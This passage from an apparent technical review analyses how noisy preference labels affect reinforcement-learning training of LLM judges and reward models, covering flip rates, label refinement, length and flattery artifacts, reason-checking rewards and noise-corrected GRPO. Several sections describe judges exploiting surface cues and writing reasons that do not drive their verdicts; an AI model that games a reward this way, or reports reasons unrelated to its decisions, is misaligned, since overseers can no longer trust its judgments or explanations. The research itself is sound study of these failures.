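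Noise that leaves J positive therefore slows learning but doesn't change the final result. With a J of 0.5, Rad and colleagues estimate that training needs about twice as many steps. The delay grows late in training. If some correct answers go unrewarded, the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, instead of 1/t² as with a perfect checker. Halving the remaining error then takes twice as many total steps, compared with about 1.4 times as many with a perfect checker.

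The researchers tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python programming problems. A program checked each solution, and they then randomly changed some of the rewards, with a separate draw for each rollout. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

| J | Correct solutions rewarded | Wrong solutions rewarded | Problems solved after training |
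|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The observed threshold matches the theoretical prediction, but the model with a J of −0.1 collapsed much faster than expected for such a small value. Rad and colleagues suspect that some solutions that would have been correct exceeded the length limit and scored zero, which would have lowered the real J. Their claim that noise doesn't affect the final result remains untested, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, while the noisy runs were still behind.

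The theory can explain why training survived 40% flipped rewards in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*. If a correct answer earns the reward 60% of the time and a wrong one 40%, J is 0.2, so learning should be slow but still go in the right direction. Zhu and Kang object that real labels don't produce this kind of noise. A wrong label in a dataset is wrong for every rollout on that example.

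### Active and inactive wrong labels

Yang and colleagues pointed out that a wrong label does active harm only if some rollout produces it. They call wrong labels of this kind active and the rest inactive.

To compare inactive and active noise, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 math problems. For inactive noise, they replaced correct labels with text the model was very unlikely to write, and for active noise, they used wrong answers from the model's own rollouts during training. They also tested a remedy, Online Label Refinement, which replaces suspicious labels with the model's most common answer. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on six math tests.

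| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Inactive, with refinement | Active | Active, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Active noise in 10% of the labels did about as much damage as inactive noise in 30%. With 90% of the labels wrong, the model trained on active noise scored lower than it had before training, while the one trained on inactive noise still gained more than 11 points from the 80 correct labels that remained. The difference was larger outside mathematics. On three tests of science and general knowledge, the model trained with half its labels wrong scored 57.2% if the noise was inactive and 49.1% if it was active. Scores don't change smoothly with the amount of noise, so a gap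 of two or three points may be chance.

This distinction helps reconcile the earlier studies. Wang and colleagues made wrong labels by randomly shifting the correct numbers. A model would seldom produce those exact numbers, so most of these labels were probably inactive. Zhu and Kang took their wrong labels from a model's own mistakes, which made them active.

The random whole numbers are harder to explain, since most should also have been inactive. Perhaps a rollout occasionally matched the number by luck. In a group of 16, a single rewarded rollout has an advantage of about +3.87, so training would strongly reinforce whatever faulty reasoning led to the lucky guess. The data had no correct labels to counteract this.

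### Replacing labels with the model's own answers

Online Label Refinement begins after five epochs of ordinary training. For each problem, it records the most common answer among the rollouts and the share of rollouts that gave it. It replaces the original label with that answer if the share has been rising quickly enough across epochs and the answer has also ranked first most often in the past. With active noise making half the labels wrong, more than 90% of the answers it selected were correct. Across noise levels, it raised the math average by 3.9 points for active noise and 3.6 for inactive noise.

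The method relies on the model learning correct answers to problems with wrong labels. This can happen because skills learned on correctly labeled problems carry over. Yang and colleagues express the condition as

γ(1 − ρ)G_c > ρG_n,

where ρ is the share of wrong labels, G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the pushes from correct and wrong labels, and γ measures how strongly learning on one problem carries over to another. If the pushes are equally large and learning carries over at full strength, so that γ is 1, training can tolerate up to half the labels being wrong. If γ is 0.5, the limit falls to a third. The proof also assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong label.

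### What changes with only two verdicts

A math problem has many possible wrong answers, which gives training some protection against label error that judges lack. Suppose 60% of the labels on one type of problem are wrong, spread evenly over ten different mistakes. The correct method still matches 40% of the labels, while each mistake matches only 6%. A judge has just two verdicts, so if 60% of the labels on one type of pair are wrong, every wrong label marks the worse answer as better, and the judge earns more reward by choosing it. A result like the one Wang and colleagues found at 60% therefore can't apply to judges.

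Nearly every wrong label also affects a judge's training, and sampling more rollouts makes this more likely. For a judge that picks the better answer 90% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong verdict rises from 57% with eight rollouts to 97% with 32, the number used to train J4R. The exceptions are labels on pairs so clear that every rollout agrees. An annotator's accidental misclick on such a pair does little harm, but training reinforces mistakes on closer pairs.

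More rollouts don't average out the error either, because all the rollouts for a pair are scored against the same label. Suppose a judge's eight rollouts split evenly between the two answers, and noise affects 20% of rewards. If each reward is flipped separately, as in Rad and colleagues' experiment, the group pushes the judge in the wrong direction only about 1% of the time. With 32 rollouts this almost never happens. But if 20% of the stored labels are wrong, training pushes the judge in the wrong direction on 20% of pairs, no matter how many rollouts it produces.

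The theory in *Rate or Fate?* needs the same adjustment. If a new label were drawn for each rollout with flip rate e, the better verdict would earn the reward with probability 1 − e and the worse one with probability e. J, the difference between these probabilities, would be 1 − 2e, the same factor by which random errors weaken the expected reward. But a stored label is the same for every rollout, so J is 1 if the label is correct and −1 if it is wrong. On a mislabeled pair, only what the judge learns from other pairs can keep it from adopting the wrong verdict.

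How much error a judge can withstand therefore depends partly on how similar its training pairs are. The annotator who overlooked a wrong unit in an answer about medicine mislabeled one pair. If hundreds of other pairs reward the judge for checking units, it may keep choosing the correct answer despite that label. If few do, it has less to counteract the mistake. Rahman and colleagues' results also suggest that a judge already good at comparing answers will cope better with noisy labels than one that has to learn the skill from them.

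Online Label Refinement looks less promising for judges. In mathematics, a model's mistakes tend to scatter over many answers, so the most common answer is often correct. A judge that prefers longer answers will make the same mistake in most of its rollouts and in every epoch, so its majority verdict could easily pass both of the method's tests. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the judge's majority verdict is correct on 80% of pairs. Replacing every label with that verdict would double the error rate to 20%. The two tests are meant to prevent this, but they check whether the judge is stable and growing more confident, not whether it is right. On a contested pair, the label may not be wrong, and the method could replace one defensible opinion with the judge's own.

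### Comparing different measures of noise

Studies may report noise as the share of labels randomized or the share flipped, and the two are easy to confuse. If researchers replace half of all A-or-B labels with coin tosses, about half of the replacements will match the original label. Only about a quarter of the labels change, so "50% random labels" means a flip rate of about 25%.

We can also convert agreement between annotators to a flip rate if we assume that they share the same underlying preferences and make independent mistakes at the same rate e. Two annotators then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². If a is their rate of agreement, J is √(2a − 1).

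| Noise | Labels reversed | J |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree 77% of the time | 13% | 0.73 |
| Researchers flip 20% of the labels | 20% | 0.60 |
| Two annotators agree 63% of the time | 24% | 0.51 |
| Coin tosses replace half the labels | 25% | 0.50 |
| Researchers flip half the labels | 50% | 0 |

Researchers and annotators agreed 63% of the time on HH-RLHF. Even if every disagreement were a mistake, about three quarters of the labels would still be correct, and the error rate would be well below the point where learning reverses. The actual error rate should be lower still, since some of the disagreement is surely real difference of opinion. But these figures are averages. A dataset with an overall flip rate of 24% could still have mostly wrong labels on particular kinds of pairs, for instance where annotators regularly miss the same flaw.

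### Tests on reward models

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 to +3 depending on which answer is better and by how much. In one experiment, they corrupted some of the labels by replacing each with a random choice from the seven grades. A random grade has a three in seven chance of favoring the opposite answer and a one in seven chance of being a tie.

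| Labels replaced at random | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

With 25% of the labels replaced, the model's score fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench but matched the clean model's on RM-Bench, a second test for reward models. Afsharrad and colleagues describe this as matching the clean model's performance. At 50%, the drops were clearer, at 8.6 and 2.5 points. Replacing half the labels leaves a J of 0.5, close to the value for annotators who agree 63% of the time. At 100%, the labels contained no information and the model was near chance. Its accuracy on its own training data barely improved over five epochs, so it hadn't memorized the random labels.

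In another experiment, they moved labels up or down by a single grade. Even when they moved every label, the model scored 84.6% on RewardBench, slightly more than with clean labels. This shows less robustness than it seems to, because moving a label by one grade can turn a slight preference into a tie but can never reverse it, so the model still learned which answer people preferred. The scores ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%, with no steady decline as the noise increased. Some of the 3.9-point drop from random labels may therefore be ordinary variation between training runs.

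These numbers may not apply to judges, because scalar reward models learn without rollouts. None of the corruption experiments described here trained a judge with reinforcement learning. In the closest test, Think-J stayed fairly steady on low-quality groups of HH-RLHF pairs, while a scalar-style classifier did worse than guessing. That suggests judges may be more robust, but nobody knew how many labels in those groups were wrong.

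A direct test would take pairs on which many annotators agree, flip a known share of the labels, and train a judge on them. A second judge could be trained at the same flip rate, but with the errors drawn separately for each rollout. Comparing the two judges would show how much of the damage comes from repeating the same wrong label.

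## Does the judge learn people's reasons or surface cues?

A judge can match many preference labels without using the reasons people had for them. Suppose longer answers tend to be more complete, so a judge that always picks the longer answer finds the better one in 70% of pairs without reading either. A judge that compares the content might find it in 90%. With perfect labels, comparing content earns more reward, so training should favor it.

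Now suppose 15% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, the careful judge matches 78% of the labels and the length rule matches 64%. If annotators instead make errors only when the longer answer is worse, and choose it half the time in those cases, the error rate is still 15% and the careful judge still matches 78%, but the length rule now matches 85%. The label-matching reward then favors the length rule over the careful judge. Length is an annotation artifact here because it predicts labels partly through the annotators' habit rather than the quality of the answers.

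### Searching the labels for cues

The simplest way to look for artifacts is to hide the text of the answers and predict the labels from one feature. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, did this with T5-base, a small language model, and measured how much information it could use:

usable information = H(label) − H(label given the input).

H is the model's average log loss on the labels, in bits. If A and B labels are equally common, one bit of information per label is enough to predict them all.

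In SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, the full text gave T5 0.117 bits of information about the labels, and the difference in length alone gave 0.066. A model that is equally sure of every prediction would match about 70% of the labels with the first amount and 65% with the second. On the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, length alone gave 0.037 bits, or about 61%. A stronger model would get more information from the text, so length would probably account for a smaller share of the information it could use.

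Zhang and colleagues then dropped SHP pairs where one comment was more than twice as long as the other, leaving 110,000 of 199,000 pairs. A chatbot trained on the remaining pairs predicted preferences almost as accurately as before, but its average answer shrank from 109 words to 57. They also found that swearing predicts labels in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, as it should. This would be a problem only if swearing alone determined every label.

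To find individual suspicious labels, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated how each training pair affects a scalar reward model's loss on a small set of trusted pairs:

influence of a pair = −∇L(trusted pairs)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(pair).

The gradients ∇L and ∇ℓ describe how the trusted loss and the pair's loss change as the model changes. Here H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive result means that giving the pair more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set. To look for length bias, the researchers used 2,629 trusted pairs in which the preferred answer was helpful and short. They tested the method by flipping 6.6% of the training labels to favor longer answers. The method ranked a flipped pair above an unflipped one about 80% of the time.

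They then applied it to the original HH-RLHF labels and asked people to review the results.

| Pairs reviewed | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most harmful influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method clearly finds labels that other people reject. But "wrong" here means a reviewer disagreed with the original annotator, who might have stood by the choice. The trusted set was also designed to favor short answers, so the search would pick out annotators who sincerely like detail as well as those who skimmed.

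### When a cue is a real preference

Long answers differ from short ones in many ways, so a correlation between length and preference can't establish that people chose answers for their length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) changed one feature at a time. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to tone it down, so that both versions being compared were rewrites. The researchers used 100 questions for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. Three people judged each pair.

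Across the five features, exaggerating a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Indifference may explain part of that disagreement, since people could answer "tie" and the formula counts a tie as a vote against the exaggerated version.

In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. When the edits isolated each feature, people's preference for lists grew stronger and their preference for jargon weakened. People apparently like lists, at least for questions of this kind, but annotators may have chosen answers with jargon because those answers had better content. The reward models disagreed with people least often on lists, at about 15%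 of pairs, and disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had the exaggerated feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17 points on jargon and 23 on vagueness, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists. Correcting for every cue as if it were an artifact can therefore remove a preference that people actually hold.

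The experiment doesn't prove that the labels caused the models' preferences. Three general-purpose models, prompted to act as evaluators, chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A judge may therefore favor some cues before its preference training begins. None of the models in this study was a judge trained with a label-matching reward.

The strength of a cue also depends on who supplies the labels. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model mark which of two answers displayed a trait more, then compared those marks with annotators' choices. Their measure is roughly the share of all pairs on which annotators chose the answer with more of the trait, minus the share on which they chose the other one. On MultiPref, where experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labeled the same pairs, the results were:

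| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordier | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More formal language | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.17 |

Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and the model may rely more on simple rules than experts do. That would fit an artifact, but experts may also just have different tastes, and the figures are correlations, which can't show which explanation is right. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers from unnamed models, the measure for wordiness was only 0.16. In PRISM, which concentrates on controversial topics, people tended to prefer more polite and less casual answers. Judges trained on these different datasets would learn somewhat different styles.

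### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

Judges write out their reasons, so researchers can check these as well as the verdicts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, compared judges' reasons with those of the annotators in HelpSteer3-Preference. GPT-5 turned the annotators' comments on each pair into a checklist of three to seven specific points. The judge listed its own reasons in order of importance and then gave its verdict. Another language model scored how fully each human point appeared in the judge's list, from 0 to 1, and could match each of the judge's reasons to only one point. The measure, which the researchers call rationale consistency, is

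overlap = total score of the best matching ÷ number of human points,

averaged over 1,000 pairs. For this test, the judge could list only five reasons.

In one pair, a user wanted ads for a product called Tips, based on the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". The human checklist had four points. Answer A never named the product, it used hashtags, its ads ran over 100 characters, and answer B left out the idea of playing in advance. People preferred B, and two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose it. o3's reasons included the missing name, the excess length and B's omission, so they covered 75% of the checklist. o3-mini's reasons were B's heading "Under 100 Characters", its emoji and its clearly labeled options, which matched none of the checklist. A reward based only on matching the human label would have given both models a score of 1.

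The checklist involves some interpretation. The user never said the limit was in characters, and answer A, at about 65 words, would meet a limit of 100 words. Disliking hashtags in an ad is also partly a matter of taste.

Wang and colleagues found that o3-mini's overlap with people's reasons was almost 50% lower than o3's over the whole test, although the two models matched human verdicts about equally often. The best of 19 models had an overlap of only about 0.4. The researchers call a right verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but their results don't imply an intention to deceive, and the term more often refers to a model that hides its goals during training.

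### Rewarding the reasons too

They then trained judges from two Qwen3 models with GRPO. One version of each earned the ordinary label-matching reward. The other earned that reward multiplied by a score for its reasons, so a wrong verdict still earned nothing. The score is average precision. For each reason that matches a human point, it takes the share of reasons matched up to that place in the judge's list. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of human points. With four human points, matches in first and third place score (1 + 2/3) ÷ 4 = 0.42, while matches in fourth and fifth place score 0.16.

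During training, both versions matched the labels about equally often, but their reasons diverged.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict reward only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap on HelpSteer3 pairs | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Overlap on creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it to the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

When rewarded only for their verdicts, the judges cited less evidence and more often gave vague reasons, such as one answer being more detailed. Wang and colleagues conclude that checking evidence carefully did little to raise the reward, so the judges came to rely on easier cues.

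Rewarding reasons also improved results on outside tests. The last two rows of the next table are for chatbots trained with rewards from the 30-billion-parameter judges.

| Test | Verdict reward only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, 14B judge | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| RM-Bench, 30B judge | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench, 14B judge | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| JudgeBench, 30B judge | 75.7% | 82.0% |
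| Arena Hard v2, creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |
| Arena Hard v2, hard prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |

Before this training, the chatbot scored 41.1% on creative writing and 12.6% on hard prompts. The difference between the two judges is clear for creative writing, but the margins of error overlap for hard prompts.

### How far the evidence goes

The fall in overlap under the verdict reward is fairly convincing because it also appeared on creative writing, where different annotators supplied the reasons. But it partly repeats the finding about one-sided praise. GPT-5 was told to keep only problems with the answers, so a judge that lists the winner's strengths will match fewer points, even if those strengths are why people preferred that answer. For the same reason, rewarding a judge for matching the checklist discourages praise almost automatically.

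The rise to 0.372 is less reliable. Hong and colleagues found that HelpSteer3-Preference contains many duplicates. After they removed ties, multilingual pairs and repeats, 918 of 1,553 validation pairs also appeared in the training set. If a similar share of Wang and colleagues' test pairs appear in their training set, the judge may have been trained on many of the test checklists. On creative writing, the reward for reasons raised overlap by only 0.014 from its starting point.

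The checklists also leave out much of the disagreement between people. Each one merges comments from three annotators, and GPT-5 had to discard subjective remarks and points the annotators contradicted each other on. If a reader preferred the warmer condolence note because it was more comforting, GPT-5 could easily have discarded that reason as subjective. In the creative-writing set, the researchers also removed pairs that annotators disagreed on, leaving 207 of 350. High overlap therefore shows that a judge notices the concrete flaws people agree on, but it shows much less about how the judge handles contested pairs.

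A language model matches the reasons, and people might match them differently. Two quite different models gave nearly identical scores (R² = 0.983), so the result doesn't depend on the choice of model. But both models could share a bias, such as giving too little credit for a vague reason that a person would understand.

A judge's written reasons may not determine its verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them. A judge could therefore learn to list the flaws that annotators mention and still choose responses by length, or check the facts carefully and then write a cursory summary.

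Some of the improvement in benchmark scores may come from extra training signal rather than from people's reasons in particular. When the reward also depends on the judge's reasons, rollouts that all match the label can still earn different rewards, so the judge keeps learning from pairs it already gets right.

The study didn't vary label noise, so its results don't show whether noisy labels caused the drift in reasons. A reward that ignores the reasons could let them deteriorate even if every label were correct. The combined reward also offers little protection against a wrong label. If only one rollout in eight matches the label and its reasons overlap at all with the annotators', GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 whether the overlap is 5% or 50%, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the only nonzero reward in the group. Written reasons might be more useful for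 finding errors before training. If an annotator chose an answer about a medicine for its "clear layout", a reviewer would have reason to check whether the annotator had missed the wrong unit.

### Checking reasons without a human checklist

A judge trained on its reasons can still reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* (2026) rewards a judge only if its reasons agree with a reference explanation. After this training, an 8-billion-parameter judge's reasons still disagreed with the reference in 34.6% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 pairs, according to Gemini 3 Pro. For a 14-billion-parameter version, the figure was 29.2%.

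A reason can also be good without resembling the reference. *Judging the Justification* therefore scores reasons on their own merits with a method called DECERT, which takes the geometric mean of three scores:

- **Soundness** is high if the evidence supports each claim and each conclusion follows. A conclusion can score no higher than its weakest premise.
- **Coverage** is the weighted share of important issues that the reasons address. A language model lists up to six issues for each pair without seeing the judge's reasons.
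- **Decision support** depends on whether the reasons are enough to justify the verdict.

The third score assumes the worst case for any criterion the judge leaves out, counting it fully against the verdict. For general questions, the criteria are correctness (0.30), following instructions (0.30), completeness (0.25) and clarity (0.15). Suppose the judge establishes only that its chosen answer follows instructions better. In the worst case, the other answer wins on the other three criteria, so the balance is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, which becomes a score of 0.30 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the judge also establishes that the answers tie on those three criteria, the balance is +0.30 and the score rises to 0.65.

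The researchers sampled eight judgments per pair and ranked them, always placing correct verdicts above incorrect ones and using the scores for reasons to order judgments with the same verdict. They then trained two 8-billion-parameter models to prefer the higher-ranked judgments, using direct preference optimization rather than reinforcement learning. Accuracy on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench was about three to four points higher than with training on verdicts alone. Since DECERT uses no human reasons, this suggests that supervising a judge's reasons can help even if they aren't people's reasons.

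The researchers also changed an important fact in one answer from each of 1,000 pairs. The Llama judge updated its assessment in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% after. This is better evidence than a well-written list because it tests whether the judge's reasons change when the answers do. As the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't establish that the reasons determine the verdict.

DECERT also moves some decisions from people to a language model, which writes the criteria and picks the important issues. Its four criteria for general questions don't include warmth, so a judge of condolence notes would have to fit warmth under another criterion or ignore it. The method can make the judge's reasons more accurate and complete without bringing them closer to what mattered to the reader.

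### Learning from annotators' comments

Hong and colleagues use people's written reasons without turning them into a checklist. Their method, self-distillation, uses one model as both student and teacher. The student gets only the preference pair and writes a judgment. The teacher also gets the annotator's one- or two-sentence explanation. For each word of the judgment, training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. After training, the student judges without the explanation.

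Unlike a label-matching reward, this gives separate feedback on the words that name the criteria. In a sample of rollouts, passages that named or defined criteria were 16.7% of the text but accounted for 44.4% of the difference between student and teacher.

The researchers got better results by training on only some of the words. They measured how much the explanation changed the model's uncertainty:

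entropy shift = student's uncertainty − teacher's uncertainty.

The shift is positive when the explanation made the teacher more certain, often of one particular word, and negative when it spread the teacher's probability over more alternatives. In one judgment of a story, the student gave an 83% probability to naming originality as a criterion. The teacher, which was given the annotator's comment stressing verifiable details, spread its probability over alternatives such as correctness and fidelity. Hong and colleagues trained on the 30% of words with the lowest shift, reasoning that this would teach the underlying idea rather than one favorite phrase.

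| Test, 30B judge | Label-matching reward (Dr. GRPO) | Self-distillation on selected words |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.1% | 80.5% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 71.8% | 79.2% |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| RewardBench 2, math | 87.4% | 84.2% |

The pattern makes sense if annotators' comments mainly help a judge choose its criteria. In mathematics the criterion is already obvious, and the label-matching reward did better there. In a separate test, the judges picked the best of eight pieces of creative writing through a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 preferred the self-distilled judge's picks to reference answers 63.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the label-trained judge's. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with these judges, and they relied on another language model to assess the writing.

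Self-distillation also depends on the annotators' comments being informative and honest. If an annotator prefers an answer because it is long but invents a more respectable reason, the student learns to give that reason too.

### Signals inside the judge

When a judge follows a surface cue, its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, may still contain information about which answer is better. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested this in *Opening LLM Judges* with 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is designed to look better. The judges' verdicts, averaged over both answer orders, matched the human labels 45.6% of the time. A probe, a small classifier trained on the activations and the human labels, matched them 84.6% of the time.

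Much of that difference comes from length. On this benchmark, always picking the shorter answer matches 79.9% of the labels, and a probe can learn to do the same. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. The judges' activations therefore contain information about quality that their verdicts don't reflect.

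The probe's advantage nearly disappears on ordinary human preferences. On Chatbot Arena, the probe matched 63.1% of labels, and the averaged verdicts matched 61.6%. On HH-RLHF, the probe did slightly worse, matching 55.5% compared with 58.2% for the verdicts. Across eight benchmarks, the probe helped most where length predicted the labels best. A probe also learns from labels, so if annotators tend to pick the longer answer without reading it, the probe can learn to favor longer answers too.

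Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between information that a probe can read, information that can change the verdict, and information that the judge used. They show the first with probes and the second by editing activations, which changed verdicts in 41 judges, but they don't claim to show the third. Running the same probe before and after label-matching training would help explain the change in written reasons that Wang and colleagues found. If the activations still contained information about quality while the written reasons grew vaguer, the judge would be reporting less of the evidence it could still recognize.

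## Can methods for learning from noisy labels repair the training?

Machine learning has a standard way to train on labels that contain errors. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues showed that anyone who knows how often labels flip can adjust the loss so that its average over noisy labels equals the loss on clean ones. If both kinds of label flip at the same rate e, the adjusted loss is

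[(1 − e) × loss on the recorded label − e × loss on the opposite label] ÷ (1 − 2e).

The subtracted term cancels the wrong labels' contribution on average over many examples, without identifying which labels are wrong. As e approaches one half, the divisor approaches zero, so each label gets a very large weight and training becomes erratic.

### Correcting the reward

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, apply the same idea to reinforcement learning:

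corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate).

The false-positive rate is how often a wrong answer receives the reward, and the false-negative rate is how often a right answer does not. The divisor is J from *Rate or Fate?*.

Suppose 20% of a judge's labels are flipped, so both rates are 0.2. A reward of 1 becomes 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1.33, and a reward of 0 becomes −0.33. The better verdict matches the label 80% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. The worse verdict averages 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. Clean labels would give the same averages.

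However, the formula only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO undoes both changes when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation. If five of eight rollouts match the label, each of those five gets an advantage of +0.77 with or without the correction.

El Mansouri and colleagues therefore change the divisor. When noise strikes each rollout separately, it makes the rewards in a group more variable than clean rewards would be, so GRPO divides by the wrong number. They estimate the clean variance by subtracting the part that noise adds. If both error rates are e, the estimate is

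(sample variance of the observed rewards − e(1 − e)) ÷ (1 − 2e)²,

and they divide by its square root. Dr. GRPO has no standard deviation to replace, so there the correction simply multiplies every advantage by 1/J.

To estimate the error rates of two existing reward models, the researchers set aside 20% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They altered numbers in half of the correct answers and counted how often each reward model misjudged the results. Altered numbers may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes, in which case the false-positive rates are too low. They then trained two small models with Dr. GRPO:

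| Model trained | Reward model | False positives | False negatives | Uncorrected accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | 2.0% | 39.2% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B | 2.0% | 39.2% | 52.5% | 59.2% |

On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

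These errors come from real reward models, which makes the results more useful than most in this field. But multiplying every advantage by 1/J is the same as raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty for drifting from the original model. Noise weakens the reward relative to that penalty, so restoring the balance is reasonable, but a developer could do the same by tuning the penalty. The rescaling may also explain an odd result with injected noise, where the corrected Llama model scored 71.0% and a model trained on clean rewards scored only 65.7%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization.

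The results for ordinary GRPO are harder to interpret. With one reward model, accuracy was 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with the reward formula alone, and 79.1% with both the formula and the new divisor. The researchers conclude that both parts are necessary, but they also argue that the reward formula alone leaves GRPO unchanged, so the 3.7-point drop is probably chance. That drop is larger than the gain from the full correction, which was 2.7 points with this reward model and 2.8 with the other.

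### Correcting the update instead

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two corrections. The backward correction uses the reward formula above and needs both error rates. The forward correction reweights the updates and needs only the false-negative rate.

The forward correction weights answers so that right ones average zero and wrong ones average below zero. It gives every accepted answer a weight equal to the false-negative rate, and every rejected answer that rate minus 1. With 20% false negatives and 10% false positives, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Training makes wrong answers less likely, which in turn makes right ones more likely. The forward correction doesn't divide by J, which helps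 explain why Cai and colleagues found this version more stable under heavy noise.

These weights also differ from the original rewards only by a constant, so subtracting the group's mean afterwards would erase the correction. Cai and colleagues avoid this in *Checking the Checkers* by applying both corrections after the group standardization, according to a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026).

According to the survey, the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats. With naturally occurring errors, the gains over an ordinary rule-based checker were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of rejected answers. This works in mathematics because the second checker can verify that 12/36 equals 1/3. To recheck a preference label, the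 second checker would have to predict which answer people prefer, which is what the judge is being trained to do.

### Stored labels defeat a constant correction

Neither group trained a judge, and the correction is even weaker for judges. All rollouts for a pair are scored against the same stored label, and there are only two verdicts, so the rollouts receive at most two different rewards. Once GRPO standardizes these rewards, the advantages depend only on how many rollouts chose each verdict and which verdict has the higher reward. A correction therefore has no effect if the verdict that matches the label still has the higher reward, even if the correction uses a different flip rate for every pair. A weight for the pair has an effect only if it multiplies the advantages after standardization.

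The new divisor isn't a safe alternative, because it subtracts the variance that separate errors would add within a group, and a stored label adds none. At a flip rate of 20%, the formula subtracts 0.16, but eight rollouts that split seven to one have a sample variance of 0.125, so the estimate is negative. El Mansouri and colleagues replace negative estimates with a small positive number. Dividing by its square root could produce a very large update on a pair the judge was nearly certain about.

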